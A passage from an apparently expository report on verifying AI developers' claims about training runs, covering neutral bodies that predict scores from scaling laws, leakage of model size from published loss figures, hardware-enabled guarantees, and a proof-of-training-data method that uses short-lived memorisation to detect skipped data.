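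The parties could give the fields to a neutral body instead of to each other. The body would apply the scaling laws and publish only the predicted scores. Its predictions could be better than any made from a public declaration, because it could use the data mixture and the settings of the smaller models. It would need skilled staff who wouldn't later take the secrets to a rival, and it would be an obvious target for spies.

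The published result can also reveal its inputs. Suppose the body announced that Model C used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and had a predicted loss of 2.27. Anyone with the loss formula could solve for the number of parameters and get two answers, 600 million or about 1.7 trillion. The second would mean only 12 billion training tokens, far too few for a model that size, so the announcement would reveal both the model's size and the amount of training data. Publishing a range of benchmark scores or omitting the exact compute total would reveal less.

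Hardware might reduce the need to trust the body's staff. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes fitting data centres with secure devices that could support claims about a run's compute, amount of data and number of parameters. These figures can be used for a first estimate of loss, but they don't measure the quality of the data, and the devices can't support claims about runs in data centres that don't have them.

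### Proofs about training data

An assessor who relies on a declared data mixture would like proof that the developer used it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this without repeating the whole run. The developer hands over the training data in order, the code and settings, and copies of the model saved during training. The developer must also use an agreed procedure to set the order of the data and the random starting values. Otherwise it could construct a false dataset that appears to produce the same model.

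The main test relies on short-lived memorisation. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well compared with held-out text, and the advantage then fades. An inspector can therefore take a small sample of the text declared for one segment of the run and measure how much the model's advantage on each passage grew during that segment. About 10% of held-out passages fall in the lowest tenth of held-out results, by definition. Far fewer of the passages that the model trained on should fall there. If the developer secretly skipped a share κ of the declared text, the share of sampled passages in the lowest tenth is

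f = (1 − κ) · f_trained + κ · f_held-out

Suppose f_trained is 1%, f_held-out is 10% and the developer skipped 30% of the text. Then f is 3.7%. The inspector doesn't know f_trained, but can divide f by f_held-out and conclude that the developer skipped at most 37% of the text.

Choi and colleagues saw the memorisation effect in GPT-2 and in open models of up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger models. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of a run. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, two thirds of the compute used to train the smallest one. The inspector can also repeat the training for suspicious segments and compare the result with the developer's saved copy.

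The method's designers don't claim that it is provably secure, and they accept that it will almost certainly miss changes to a few data points. The method could confirm that most of a declared mixture is genuine, which matters for predicting general ability. It would give much weaker support to a claim that the developer had removed a small amount of text about biological weapons. Reinforcement learning may also need a different test, because the model generates much of its own training text.

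The inspector must also see the data and the weights. Choi and colleagues assume the inspector can keep them secret, and leave protecting them from the inspector to later work. A company might accept such an inspection by its own government, but a rival state would probably refuse unless a neutral body ran the check or it ran on hardware that both sides trusted.
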